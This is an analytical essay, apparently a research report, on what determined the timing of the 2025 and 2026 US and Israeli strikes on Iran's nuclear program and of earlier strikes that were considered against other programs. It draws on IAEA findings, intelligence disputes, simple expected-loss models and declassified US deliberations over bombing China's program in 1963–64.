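The Israeli army's spokesman, Effie Defrin, said more specifically that Iran had set up a secret program in which senior scientists had experimented on all the components of a weapon, and he called this "unequivocal proof". According to *The Intelligence Behind the Strike*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, Israeli officials mentioned a uranium metal core and a neutron initiator, the part that starts the chain reaction. Monash Lens' *Israel's attack on Iran* reports that the "final straw" was Israeli intelligence intercepting proof of trigger components and successful weaponization experiments.

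Those experiments would be the best candidate for a threshold crossed in June if Israel had learned of them that month, but the public chronology suggests that it was already planning to attack. Just Security writes that Netanyahu shared Israel's assessment that Iran was racing toward a weapon with President Trump on 4 February 2025, and that by mid-February the US military had drafted options for hitting Iran's nuclear sites. Monash Lens itself reports that Netanyahu approved the attack plan in November 2024 and that Israel nearly launched it in April and again in May. Later intelligence may have strengthened the decision, but it cannot have started the planning.

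Netanyahu said that Iran could produce a weapon within months, or that it could take a year. Albright and colleagues had written in March that Iran could test a device underground or field a crude weapon six months after deciding to, and that warheads for missiles would take about two years. INSS expected the device to take several months but less than a year. Netanyahu's range fits estimates that analysts had already published, so it is not evidence that the remaining time had suddenly shortened.

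Lyman cites a February 2025 New York Times report that Iran was considering a crash program to build, within months, a simple nuclear weapon too big for a ballistic missile. If scientists prepared for such a program in advance, they would shorten the time between an order and a bomb, and few outsiders would see the preparations.

### The IAEA's report and the board's vote

On 31 May 2025 the IAEA published its regular survey of Iran's stocks and centrifuges, along with a review of Iran's past undeclared activities that its board of governors had requested in November 2024. *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) lists the review's new findings. In 2003 Iranian engineers carried out four explosive tests of full-scale hemispheres of the kind that compress a bomb's core. They also made neutron sources and tested them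 in smaller implosion systems. They planned a "cold test", which is a test of a complete weapon with natural or depleted uranium in place of the real core, but the IAEA did not know whether they carried it out.

These are serious findings about events 22 years earlier. The agency found "no credible indications" of a current, undeclared structured program of this kind, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* emphasizes. Albright and colleagues object to the word "structured". They hold that Iran reduced and disguised its weapons work after 2003 but did not end it, and that the agency's wording hides this. Their account doesn't include a particular event in 2025 either.

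Albright and colleagues wrote in March that a shortage of weapons-grade uranium had been the main obstacle to Iran's 2003 crash program to build five weapons. By 2025 Iran could enrich enough uranium for five weapons in well under a month. Whatever experiments Israel detected, Iran's engineers had already tried out much of the other work needed to build a weapon.

On 12 June, the day before the attack, the IAEA board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, that Iran was in breach of its safeguards obligations, according to UN Geneva (2025). It was the first such finding in 20 years. The resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025), faulted Iran for failing since 2019 to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites and said the agency could not verify that Iran had not diverted nuclear material to weapons. It also supported a diplomatic solution and mentioned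 the talks between the United States and Iran.

The vote is the only dated event whose timing matches the attack to the day. But it concerned explanations Iran had not given, and the board did not claim that Iran was building a bomb. Israel could also anticipate the vote, since the board's meeting was due to open on 9 June and diplomats were already discussing a resolution. An operation with some 200 aircraft and agents inside Iran takes far longer than a day to prepare, so the vote cannot have caused the attack, though it may have given Israel a convenient diplomatic moment.

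Grossi told CNN on 17 June that the IAEA had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*. The bombing did not settle the matter, and when the board passed another resolution in June 2026, the IAEA (2026) recorded that it had been unable to draw a conclusion about Iran for the previous year.

### The American assessment and Ratcliffe's reply

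US intelligence agencies wrote in their annual threat assessment of March 2025 that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not restarted the weapons program he halted in 2003, though he was probably under growing pressure to do so. They also noted that Iranians had begun to discuss nuclear weapons openly after decades of taboo. The United States had received Israel's assessment the month before.

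Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, presented this judgment to Congress. After Trump said publicly that she was wrong, she wrote on 20 June that Iran could produce a weapon "within weeks to months, if they decide to finalize the assembly". Her two statements could both be true, since the first is about whether Khamenei had given an order and the second is about how long the work would take once he did, but many people took the second as a reversal. Her emphasis did change, and "weeks" is hard to reconcile with the six months that Albright and colleagues expected.

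John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, argued at a closed Senate hearing on 17 June that the lack of an order to build a bomb hardly mattered. He compared Iran to a football team that had marched 99 yards to the one-yard line, and mocked the idea that "they don't have the intention to score". The comparison closely fits the enrichment figures, since Iran had done about 99% of the separative work needed for weapons-grade uranium, but it leaves out the work of building the device. A team at the one-yard line also has to play on, whereas the Arms Control Association estimated that Iran had stayed at the threshold for more than a year.

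The worked example can show when Ratcliffe's argument holds. With its invented numbers, the attacker strikes once the chance of a finished bomb within the year exceeds 2.5%. If the device takes six months after the order, only an order in the first half of the year can produce a bomb by the end of it. If the order is also equally likely at any time, the attacker should strike once it puts the chance of an order during the year above 5%, or above about 2% if the loss from an Iranian bomb were twice as large. An attacker who thought Khamenei was under growing pressure could easily reach either number without any evidence of an order.

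If building a device takes a full year, Iran could not have a bomb until a year after ordering one. An attacker could then wait for the order, provided it would learn of the order and could still hit the program afterward. The dispute therefore depends partly on how long weaponization takes and how likely it is to be detected, both of which Ratcliffe's image leaves out. The Arms Control Association, which opposed the strikes, concedes that weaponization is harder to detect and disrupt than enrichment. That is a reason to strike before an order, but it applied as much in 2024 as in June 2025.

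### Material, decision and device

When officials said Iran was "close" to a bomb, they could have meant that it had enough uranium for one, that its leader had decided to build one, or that its engineers had nearly finished one. The evidence for these three claims differs a good deal.

| Possible threshold | Position by 13 June 2025 |
|---|---|
| 60% uranium for one bomb | Passed by August 2023 |
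| 60% uranium for five bombs | Passed between October 2024 and February 2025 |
| 60% uranium for ten bombs | Passed around 10 June 2025 |
| Enrichment to 90% | Inspectors reported no move to it |
| Uranium metal for a core | None known since small laboratory amounts in 2021 |
| An order to build a bomb | None according to US intelligence; Israel alleged a secret program |
| A finished device | Nobody claimed that Iran had one |

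The only threshold in the table that Iran demonstrably crossed in June 2025 was having enough uranium for a tenth bomb, and the date of that crossing depends on how much uranium is assumed to be wasted. Using the IAEA's planning quantity, Iran would have crossed it in late May. No government cited this threshold as a reason for war.

Converting enriched uranium gas to metal is the step most like a reactor's start-up. Iran would have had to take this step, and a line for it at Isfahan was installed and ready to operate. Inspectors confirmed on 13 May that no nuclear material had entered the line. The IAEA could have seen and dated Iran's first use of it with highly enriched uranium. The warning would have been short, because the conversion itself takes one to three weeks, according to the Arms Control Association, which cites IAEA estimates. Iran could also have done the conversion in a small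 secret plant, which Lyman thinks was well within its abilities.

Whether Iran had ordered a weapon built remains in dispute. Just Security attributes the split between Israeli and American analysts to different readings of Iran's intentions, with Israel believing that the defeats of Hezbollah and other allies had pushed Tehran toward a bomb. The Arms Control Association says that neither government, nor the IAEA, presented evidence of a new decision. The Cipher Brief's article argues that either Western intelligence failed badly or the case for war was politicized. A third possibility is that Iranian scientists may have been working on components, with or without permission, while Khamenei had still not ordered a weapon. Israel would then have been right about the experiments and the Americans right about the order. Nobody outside the two governments can test this until Israel publishes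 its intelligence.

In the Institute for Science and International Security's *X space on Iran December 2025* (2025), David Albright was asked what had led Israel to attack, and he spoke of a growing concern that the weapons program was "advancing too quickly". The program's speed helps explain why Israel was willing to attack in 2025 rather than in 2023. It does not explain why Israel attacked in June, because a program can advance too quickly for months without reaching any particular point. Iran's weakened air defenses, the stalled nuclear talks and Washington's attitude also affected the timing.

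## Military opportunity and hardened targets in the attacks on Iran of 2025 and 2026

Even when a nuclear program is not advancing, its sites can become too well protected to strike, or a good opportunity to strike can arise. Israeli leaders argued over both possibilities for more than a decade before they attacked Iran.

### The "zone of immunity", 2010–2012

Ehud Barak argued for delaying a strike on Syria's reactor in 2007 but for acting quickly against Iran. In 2011, when he was still defense minister, he and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu believed that Israel had to strike Iran, according to an opinion column in The Jerusalem Post (2025) published on the day of the June 2025 attack.

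Barak was worried mainly about the plant at Fordow, where Iran began enriching uranium to 20% in January 2012. He warned that the program was entering the "zone of immunity", where bombing could no longer stop it, and in a television interview in November 2011 he said this was about nine months away. In his view, Israel had to act while Iran was still filling Fordow with centrifuges, regardless of how close Iran was to a bomb and even if its leaders had not yet decided to build one.

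Fordow would be safe from Israeli bombs sooner than from American ones. The heaviest penetrating bomb Israel was known to have, the GBU-28, weighs about 5,000 pounds. The United States was bringing the GBU-57 into service, which weighs about 30,000 pounds and needs a B-2 bomber to carry it. The usual published estimate is that a GBU-57 can break through about 200 feet of earth. Fordow lies about 300 feet down, so even American crews would have to drop several bombs into the same hole. In early 2012 the Pentagon was still paying to improve the weapon, and improvements could push the American protection deadline back further.

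American officials paid more attention to the completion deadline. Leon Panetta, the defense secretary, said in January 2012 that Iran would need about a year to build a bomb once it decided to, and another year or two before it could deliver one. Washington expected to detect that decision in time to act. Israel would detect it too, but by then might be unable to destroy Fordow.

After that point Israel would have to rely on the United States, and the worked example can show how much trust this required. Suppose that Iran cannot finish a bomb this year and has a 5% chance in each later year. Israel can strike now at a loss of 20 but cannot strike at all from next year. If nobody strikes, one program in three ends in a bomb, for an average loss of about 33. Let q be the probability, in Israel's judgment, that the United States would strike instead, and suppose that Iranian retaliation would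 then cause Israel a loss of 10. With a 10% chance that the program ends by itself this year, waiting has an expected cost of

0.9 × [33.3(1 − q) + 10q].

This is less than 20 when q is above about 0.48. If Iran would not retaliate against Israel for an American raid, the threshold falls to one in three. A minister who put the chance of an American strike at 50% could reasonably wait, while one who put it at 20% could reasonably vote to attack. President Barack Obama tried to raise Israel's estimate in March 2012 by saying that his policy was to prevent an Iranian bomb rather than contain a nuclear-armed Iran.

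Israel's security chiefs opposed a strike. Meir Dagan, who had brought the photographs of the Syrian reactor to Olmert and led the Mossad until early 2011, said Israel should act only "when the knife is at the throat". In recordings that Israeli television broadcast in 2015, Barak said that the army chief would not confirm the plan was ready in 2010, two senior ministers turned against it in 2011, and a joint exercise with American forces interfered in 2012. The Jerusalem Post's columnist says instead that Barak changed his mind and that Netanyahu lacked the courage to give the order. Each account makes someone look better, but in all of them Israel's own politics and readiness prevented the strike.

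By November 2012, when Barak's three quarters of a year had passed, Iran had filled Fordow with about 2,800 centrifuges, though it was running only a quarter of them. An Israeli raid might no longer have stopped enrichment there, but diplomacy did for a time. Iran stopped enriching to 20% under an interim deal in November 2013, and the 2015 agreement barred enrichment at Fordow for 15 years. Iran resumed enrichment there in 2019, after the United States had left the agreement, and Israel still had no bomb that could reach the centrifuges.

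### The opening in 2024 and the date in June 2025

Iran's defenses and allies were much weaker by the end of 2024. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Conflict With Iran* (2026) describes how this happened. In April 2024 Israel killed two Iranian generals in Damascus, and Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles in its first direct attack on Israeli territory. Israel later killed Hezbollah leader Hassan Nasrallah and Hamas leader Yahya Sinwar. Iran fired 180 ballistic missiles at Israel in October, and Israel responded by bombing Iranian air defenses and missile factories. In December the Assad government fell in Syria.

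These events reduced the harm Israel could expect to suffer if it struck Iran (K in the worked example). Israeli pilots faced fewer anti-aircraft missiles over Iran and could cross Syria more safely. Hezbollah, whose rockets had been a large part of Iran's threatened retaliation, could no longer fire many. Iran could repair some of this damage, so K would probably rise again.

Netanyahu approved the attack plan in November 2024, soon after the October raid. JNS's *The untold story of the Iran war* reports that in January 2025 an Israeli official met separately with a minister close to Netanyahu and with the army chief, and left convinced that an attack was only a matter of time. The Nightly's *Benjamin Netanyahu decided on Iran war last year*, reprinted from The Washington Post, quotes Netanyahu as saying that he had made the decision "several months ago", began working out the details in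 April, and chose the exact timing only two weeks ahead.

Israel therefore decided to attack long before the IAEA's report of 31 May, but it may have chosen the day much closer to then. Two weeks before the attack on 13 June was 30 May, the day before the report. The report may have encouraged Netanyahu to set the date, although Israel had little to learn from its figures.

The American negotiating timetable fits the date better. In the spring of 2025 President Trump gave Iran sixty days to make a deal. Counted from the start of talks on 12 April, the sixty days ended on 11 June, and Israel attacked on 13 June. Israel had come close to attacking in April and May, but it needed American help with air defense and wanted American bombers for Fordow, so it had good reason to let Trump's deadline pass first.

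Israeli officials also feared that the talks would produce a deal. One told The Washington Post of concern that an agreement negotiated by Trump's envoy, Steve Witkoff, would still let Iran get a bomb eventually. A former senior official mentioned the coming retirement of General Kurilla, the American commander who had helped Israel make war plans that spring. Either an agreement or Kurilla's departure could have made an Israeli attack harder to carry out, though neither would have brought Iran closer to a weapon.

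CSIS's *Why the United States Acted Now Against Iran* (2025), by Kari Bingen and Clayton Swope, argues that the United States had a window to strike because Israeli attacks had left Iran's air defenses "in shambles" and Iran would almost certainly rebuild them. It adds that there might never have been a better time. Bingen and Swope also say that Iran walked away from the talks and let Trump's deadline pass with no substantive response. That is hard to reconcile with the diplomatic calendar. Iran had rejected American terms on enrichment but was still negotiating. Responsible Statecraft points out that Iran had been in talks since April and that Oman confirmed another round in Muscat the day before Israel attacked.

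The United States joined nine days into the war. Fordow's halls were too deep for any weapon Israel had, so the United States would have to bomb them. On 19 June the White House said that Trump would decide within two weeks whether to strike, but he may already have decided. Axios' *At Trump's request, Israel cleared way for U.S. bombers in Iran* (2025) reports that he made up his mind that week and then personally asked Netanyahu to help prepare the way. Seven B-2s arrived in the early hours of 22 June, Iranian time. They dropped two GBU-57s on Natanz and twelve on Fordow, where they aimed at two ventilation shafts so that each bomb followed the last one down.

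Israel had made a raid less risky for Trump than it had been for any earlier American president. Iran responded to the raid with a limited missile attack on an American base in Qatar, and Trump announced a ceasefire on 23 June. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the IAEA judged that the bombing had delayed the program by only months.

### The attack of 28 February 2026

Eight months later the United States and Israel attacked again, though Iran had less of a nuclear program left to attack. Davenport (2026), in *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks*, writes that satellite images showed cleanup at the bombed sites and continued activity at others, but no sign that Iran had restarted work that could lead to a bomb. Iran's uranium enriched to 60% was probably intact but still out of reach after the 2025 bombing. Grossi said on 2 March that the IAEA saw no structured program to make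 weapons.

Trump gave several reasons for the war. In a video on the day of the attack, he said that Iran had tried to rebuild its nuclear program and was developing missiles that could soon reach the United States. He also urged Iranians to take over their government. The Council on Foreign Relations lists his aims as destroying Iran's missiles and navy, preventing an Iranian bomb, and cutting Iran's support for allied armed groups. A US official complained that Iran could make 100 missiles a month.

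The complaint about missiles best explains the timing. Missiles are Iran's main means of retaliation, so a growing arsenal raises K even if Iran is not enriching uranium. At 100 a month, Iran could have added about 400 missiles between the end of February and the end of June. Jewish Virtual Library's *The U.S.-Israeli Joint War on Iran* says Iran reportedly already had more missiles than before the 2025 war. The growing arsenal gave the attackers a reason to strike early in the year, but not in any particular week.

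Iran was also in political trouble. Its currency had collapsed, and mass protests broke out in late December 2025. According to estimates, the authorities killed more than 6,000 protesters. Trump threatened to intervene and then backed away, while the United States assembled its largest force in the Middle East since 2003.

Negotiators met for a third round in Geneva on 26 February. An official familiar with the talks told Davenport that Iran had offered to pause enrichment, resume it later only to fuel reactors, accept monitoring and stop accumulating enriched uranium gas. Oman's foreign minister said a deal was "within our reach". American officials said Iran was not serious, because it had turned down an offer of free nuclear fuel and insisted on enriching its own uranium. Trump said on 27 February that he was not happy with the progress, and the bombing began the next day.

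Reports differ on when the two governments fixed the date:

- An Israeli defense official said they had planned the operation for months and chosen the launch date weeks earlier, according to Reuters' *Israel's operation against Iran was coordinated with US, Israeli official says* (2026). The Jerusalem Post also reported a date set well in advance, with most of Israel's security cabinet receiving final confirmation only the day before.
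- Shoval (2026), in *Operation 'Lion's Roar'*, wrote that planners worked out the attack over several weeks and settled the precise timing in the last few days.
- The JC's *Trump and Netanyahu decided on war timing in phone call* places the decision in a conversation on 26 February, the day of the Geneva talks.

These accounts fit together if the leaders chose a provisional date weeks ahead and confirmed it by telephone on the 26th. According to The Nightly's *The CIA helped pinpoint a gathering of Iranian leaders. Then Israel struck*, the CIA learned that Ayatollah Ali Khamenei and other leaders would meet in Tehran on Saturday morning, and the two governments then changed the hour of a planned night attack to catch them. The attack killed Khamenei. RUSI's *Missing Intelligence* calls the information decisive in the decision to strike immediately, but if the Israeli official was right, the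 war would have started within days anyway.

The month of the attack had a different cause, according to the journalist Amit Segal, whose account Jewish Virtual Library summarizes. He says Israel and the United States had been planning a campaign against Iran's missiles for around June 2026. The schedule changed after Washington showed interest in a wider campaign against the regime, which Netanyahu discussed in a meeting on 29 December 2025. This is one journalist's version, but it would explain why the attack came before the missile campaign was due.

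### Which factors moved the dates

To tell whether a factor caused the timing of a war or was only an occasion for it, we can ask whether the attack would still have come at about the same time without that factor, if everything else had stayed the same. Nobody can run this experiment, but the planning records give some idea of the answer.

| Attack | Factor taken away | Likely effect on the date |
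|---|---|---|
| Israel, 13 June 2025 | Iran's losses in 2024 | Months later, or no attack without American help |
| Israel, 13 June 2025 | Trump's sixty days | Earlier, in April or May |
| Israel, 13 June 2025 | Growth of the 60% stock that spring | Little or none |
| Israel, 13 June 2025 | IAEA board vote of 12 June | None |
| United States, 22 June 2025 | Israel's campaign | No attack that month |
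| Both, 28 February 2026 | American interest in a wider campaign | About June 2026, against missiles |
| Both, 28 February 2026 | The leaders' meeting in Tehran | A night attack at about the same time |
| Both, 28 February 2026 | Nuclear progress since June 2025 | None, because there was no sign of any |

The first row is the least certain. Iran's air defenses did not stop Israeli aircraft in October 2024, when they were in better condition, so Israel might have been able to suppress them in 2025 too. The collapse of Hezbollah may have mattered more, because Israel was less able to limit retaliation from Lebanon than to suppress Iran's air defenses.

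The timing of Israel's intelligence also makes the 2025 result harder to interpret. The Jerusalem Post's column says that Iran began a push for a weapon during the year before the attack, and that the air force set up a special planning team after military intelligence and the Mossad noticed. If so, a change in the program prompted the planning. But Iran's allies were collapsing in the same months, and the public record is not enough to separate the two influences. The column also warns that Khamenei's supposed order might be "a mirage".

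The nuclear program still explains why Iran was the target. Without Iran's large stock of near-weapons-grade uranium, Israel would have had much less reason to attack in 2025, and the United States would have had almost no reason to send B-2s to Fordow. But that reason had existed since at least 2023, and the attack came only when there was a better opportunity.

By contrast, Israel called off its first planned raid on Osirak because the reactor's start-up seemed further off. The closest equivalent in Iran was the summer of 2025, when bombing halted enrichment, but the attackers struck again in February 2026 without waiting for it to resume.

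The 2026 war is also a weaker example of a counterproliferation strike than the 2025 one. Its targets included Iran's navy, missiles and government, and a state with such broad aims can choose when to attack for reasons that have little to do with uranium.

### The June deal and the renewed fighting

The war spread well beyond Iran as Iranian missiles and drones hit American bases and Gulf states. Iran also closed the Strait of Hormuz, a major oil and gas route, causing a worldwide energy shock. A two-week ceasefire began on 7 April, and on 14 June the two sides agreed on an interim deal, mediated by Pakistan, that included a sixty-day halt to the fighting and the reopening of the strait.

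The draft deal's nuclear terms were limited. AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) reports that, according to officials who read the draft to journalists, Iran would at minimum dilute its enriched uranium, while Washington would waive sanctions without ending them. Dilution means mixing the material with uranium that contains less uranium-235. If Iran diluted its 60% stock to 5%, the enrichment work left for one bomb would be about 19 times as great, and Iran would need working centrifuges to do it. On paper, this would have given more warning than any recent bombing raid could guarantee.

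The truce broke down within a month. Iran attacked commercial ships, the United States bombed targets near the strait, and on 8 July Trump declared the ceasefire "over". Axios' *With Iran ceasefire "over," Trump shifts to battle for Hormuz* (2026) observed that a war begun partly to destroy the rest of the nuclear program had become a fight over shipping. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. restores blockade on Iran after its attacks on ships* (2026) reports that the US military said on 14 July that it had restored its blockade of Iranian ports. The July strikes followed attacks on ships, so they provide almost no evidence about how states time attacks on nuclear programs.

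### Pickaxe Mountain

Barak's argument has come up again over Pickaxe Mountain, a site near Natanz that may be too deep even for the GBU-57. Iran has been tunneling there since about 2020, and analysts have estimated that the halls are 80 to 100 meters down or deeper. Yeung (2026) reported in *What is Pickaxe Mountain, Iran’s secretive facility* that Israel believes Iran has stored part of its enriched uranium and some advanced centrifuges there. In July 2026 Trump said the United States would very probably hit the area "pretty soon".

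*Why the US and Israel have not struck Iran's Pickaxe Mountain* (Ben-Yishai, 2026) reports that Western intelligence had watched centrifuges going into the mountain since the fall of 2025. The article gives three conditions for an attack: proof of nuclear activity inside, a replenished American stock of bunker-busting bombs, and planning accurate to within meters. All three take time to meet, although the example of Fordow in 2012 would suggest that the attackers should have hurried to strike before the site became too well protected. *Iran's Pickaxe mountain tests limits of Trump's military options* (Al-Monitor, 2026) reported in September that a Pentagon agency had hurried to test munitions that may go deeper than the GBU-57.

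The worked example reverses if the attacker expects a better weapon. Suppose that a strike would bring a loss of 40 today, because it might fail, and 20 next year with a new bomb. Even if Iran had a one-in-five chance of finishing a weapon in the meantime, waiting would bring an expected loss of 0.2 × 100 + 0.7 × 20 = 34, which is less than 40. Deeply buried targets can therefore lead an attacker to delay as well as to hurry. Iran can dig deeper while American engineers work on the bomb, so neither side can be certain that delay helps it.

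Trump's decisions so far are consistent with seeing no urgent deadline for an attack. In July he discussed striking the mountain but did not authorize it, according to the Washington Examiner's *US enters new normal of increased strikes against Iran*. On 2 August, International Business Times' *Iran Ridicules Trump's Warnings as 'Psychological Warfare' After He Cancels Planned Strikes* (2026) reported that he claimed to have called off planned attacks to give diplomacy a chance. In September, with the war in its seventh month, Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) suggested that Iran's case for building a weapon might be growing.

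### Where matters stood in early December 2026

The uranium is the more pressing problem, and Iran may be moving it. On 13 November the IAEA reported regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan, where it believes Iran keeps its uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) presumes that the agency is worried about Iran taking some of it to the new enrichment plant in the same complex. If Iran divided the stock among several hidden places, even the largest bomb would not solve the problem. Inspectors could see little of this, since Murphy reported on 19 November that they had visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr in the latest quarter.

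A government that acted on protection deadlines would treat the traffic at Isfahan as a reason to strike soon. Forecasts in November disagreed about whether the fighting would escalate. Western officials thought new American mass strikes had become more likely, according to a Bloomberg story relayed in Newsroom America's *FDD Brief* (2026), though the reason given was escalating skirmishes. The Arms Control Association thought escalation unlikely because Trump would face opposition from both parties. His party had just lost the midterm elections, and Vice President JD Vance blamed the war for the loss. On 12 November Trump said the United States did not need a deal with Iran, and took Vance off the negotiations.

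On 4 December Iran's top security official called the country's seven conditions for reopening the strait non-negotiable, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*. The US Navy was still enforcing the blockade, which Trump presents as an alternative to both new attacks and an agreement. He has also said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes once it forms a new government. The timing of that depends on coalition talks in Jerusalem.

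## Strikes considered before a milestone and not carried out

A list of completed strikes cannot show that an approaching milestone leads to an attack, because it leaves out every program that reached its milestone without being attacked. Israel bombed Osirak and al-Kibar shortly before their reactors were due to start, but Fordow, which Israel chose not to bomb in 2012, is one of the omitted cases. Others are the programs of China, North Korea, Pakistan, South Africa and Israel itself, each of which another government had considered bombing.

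These cases are harder to study than actual strikes because governments can keep a rejected plan secret for decades. China is the only case for which enough documents have come out to follow the debate month by month.

### China: the options under Kennedy

Mao Zedong ordered work on nuclear weapons in January 1955. The Soviet Union helped at first but withdrew its support at the end of the decade, and Chinese engineers continued alone. In *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, Burr and Richelson (2000) used declassified documents to reconstruct how the US government considered responding.

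President John F. Kennedy thought a Chinese bomb would be intolerable, as his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the CIA in January 1963. William Foster, who ran the US arms control agency, remembered Kennedy musing that "an anonymous airplane" might destroy the Chinese facilities, since there were only a couple of them.

In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, sent the Pentagon a list of measures that might force China to accept a nuclear test ban. The measures ranged from diplomatic pressure to sabotage, a blockade, air raids and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon on a single Chinese target. The list also included a South Korean invasion of North Korea to put pressure on China's border. The acting chairman, General Curtis LeMay, nevertheless called the use of open force unrealistic, since China might sign a ban under pressure and then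 break it, and an American attack could lead to retaliation and a wider war.

The Chiefs thought an attack would be much safer if Moscow took part or at least approved. They also believed Moscow could influence Beijing better than Washington could. Burr and Richelson (2001) note in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* that this belief underestimated how badly the Soviet Union and China had fallen out. Bundy raised the subject with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, in May, but Dobrynin would not discuss it. At a White House meeting on 21 June, Foster spoke of an "accidental drop" on the Chinese facilities. The phrase is missing from the State Department's published history but survives in another participant's diary, according to Unredacted's *the possibility of an accidental drop on chinese nuclear facilities* (2014).

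Kennedy tried again in July, when Averell Harriman went to Moscow to negotiate the test ban. Harriman's instructions were to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese program himself or accept American action. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy meant bombing. Khrushchev showed no interest in any action, and said that China would become more restrained once it had the bomb, because countries without one shouted the loudest. He was still trying to repair relations with Beijing, so he could hardly discuss an attack on a fellow communist state with the Americans.

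In September 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo, Taiwan's security chief, offered Taiwanese soldiers for commando raids on the Chinese nuclear sites and asked Washington for aircraft and technical help. Kennedy, who did not want to repeat the failed 1961 landing of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs, asked whether planes could carry 300 to 500 men to Baotou, deep inside China, without being shot down. The CIA kept studying a raid until at least early 1964. In December 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff finished a plan for a conventional air attack, but it needed so many flights that they suggested considering nuclear weapons as well.

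American planners also had in mind a deadline after which bombing a reactor would spread fallout. Spy plane photographs taken in March 1963 revealed the nuclear complex at Baotou, and analysts mistook part of it for a small plutonium reactor. That fall a Taiwanese crew tried to fly over it with an infrared camera to find out whether the reactor was running and therefore off limits to bombers, but the flight failed. Baotou had no plutonium reactor. The plant made a uranium compound used in enrichment, so it had no reactor startup like the one that set the date of the Osirak strike.

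### China: the decision to let the test happen

Kennedy died in November 1963 without having received a full analysis of what an attack would achieve. The following April, Robert Johnson (1964) wrote one for the State Department, *An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action*, after discussions with the CIA and the Pentagon.

He wrote that early action was preferable to late action because delay would make an attack harder. After a first test, other countries would increasingly treat China as a legitimate nuclear power, and an attack would be more difficult to justify. Once China had a stock of bombs, the United States would have to hit airfields and missile sites as well as factories. Begin would later make this argument for early action about Osirak.

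He still advised against an unprovoked attack. An earlier paper of his had argued that a nuclear China would stay cautious, because the United States could destroy it and China could not do the same in return. A strike also had practical problems:

- American intelligence knew of two production sites, at Baotou and Lanzhou, and suspected two other areas.
- China might retaliate against Taiwan.
- Bombing would put the known sites out of operation for perhaps four or five years, after which the United States might have to attack again in worse conditions.
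- A longer delay would mean destroying laboratories, which look like ordinary buildings from the air, and probably killing scientists.

The worked example assumed that a strike ends a program for good, and the estimate of four or five years allows a more realistic version. Suppose that the bomb is certain to arrive soon, so that doing nothing brings the full loss L. A strike brings the loss K and delays the bomb by n years. It prevents the loss L only if the program ends for some other reason during the delay, which has probability s in each year. Striking is then better when

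K < L × [1 − (1 − s)^n].

With K = 20, L = 100 and a delay of five years, the strike is worthwhile if s is above about 4.4% a year. At the 10% used earlier, the right side is 41, so the strike is clearly worthwhile. At 2% the right side is 9.6, and the attacker should let the bomb arrive. If the loss from the bomb were 50, s would have to be nearly 10%. The formula ignores any direct benefit of five years without a Chinese bomb, so it somewhat understates the case for striking.

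American officials had reason to put s low for China, because Mao had kept the program going after losing Soviet help. They disagreed mainly about L. Bundy wrote "I'm for this" on a memo about a possible strike, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*, though Burr and Richelson think he may have meant only that he supported further study. Henry Rowen, a senior Pentagon civilian, called the 15-year consequences of a Chinese bomb "horrendous" and suspected that the first Soviet test had encouraged Stalin to launch the Korean War. Walt Rostow, the State Department's planning chief, replied that the Soviets had advanced less after getting the bomb than before.

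Rowen's office went further that October, forecasting that by 1980 any serious conflict with China might mean 100 million American deaths (Burr 2014, *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*). No other part of the government took such an alarming view. China behaved more cautiously than Kennedy and Bundy had feared, and Burr and Richelson conclude that an attack would have done far more harm than good. But Rowen had also warned that China might share nuclear technology, and China later helped Pakistan develop nuclear weapons.

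Satellite photographs from early August showed a tower at Lop Nur, in China's far west, and on 26 August the CIA reported that the site could be ready within two months. But it expected no test before 1965 because it thought China lacked the plutonium. Allen Whiting, a China specialist at the State Department, disagreed. He was sure the Chinese would not have built the tower unless a test was near, according to Burr's *The United States, China, and the Bomb*.

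On 15 September 1964 Bundy met Secretary of State Dean Rusk, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and CIA director John McCone. They decided to let the Chinese test take place rather than make an unprovoked attack alone. They kept the option of hitting the sites if war broke out with China for other reasons, and they wanted to ask Moscow once more about joint action. President Lyndon Johnson approved this the same day. Ten days later Bundy had lunch with Dobrynin, who told him in effect that Moscow already took a Chinese bomb for granted.

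Johnson faced an election in seven weeks and was running as the peace candidate against Barry Goldwater, a hawk. Burr and Richelson leave open how much the election influenced him, since he did authorize the approach to Moscow, which could have led to an attack. He was also anxious to avoid war with China over Vietnam. The 1981 election may have pushed Begin toward a strike.

An attack on Baotou and Lanzhou would probably no longer have prevented the test, but the advisers could not have known this. Lanzhou had produced its first satisfactory highly enriched uranium in January 1964, and another complex, Jiuquan, had made the first nuclear parts for a bomb by April. Workers at Jiuquan assembled the test device, including its core, on 19 August. Robert Johnson, meanwhile, had described Lanzhou as incomplete. On 15 October the CIA conceded that a test could come at any time and predicted one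 within six to eight months. China exploded its bomb the next day, and debris collected by American aircraft showed that it contained uranium rather than plutonium.

Some Americans had earlier wanted the Soviet Union as a partner against China, but the Soviet view of the danger changed too late. After border clashes in 1969, Soviet officials sounded out the United States about military action against China. By then President Richard Nixon was seeking better relations with Beijing and was not interested.

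### North Korea, 1994 to 2006

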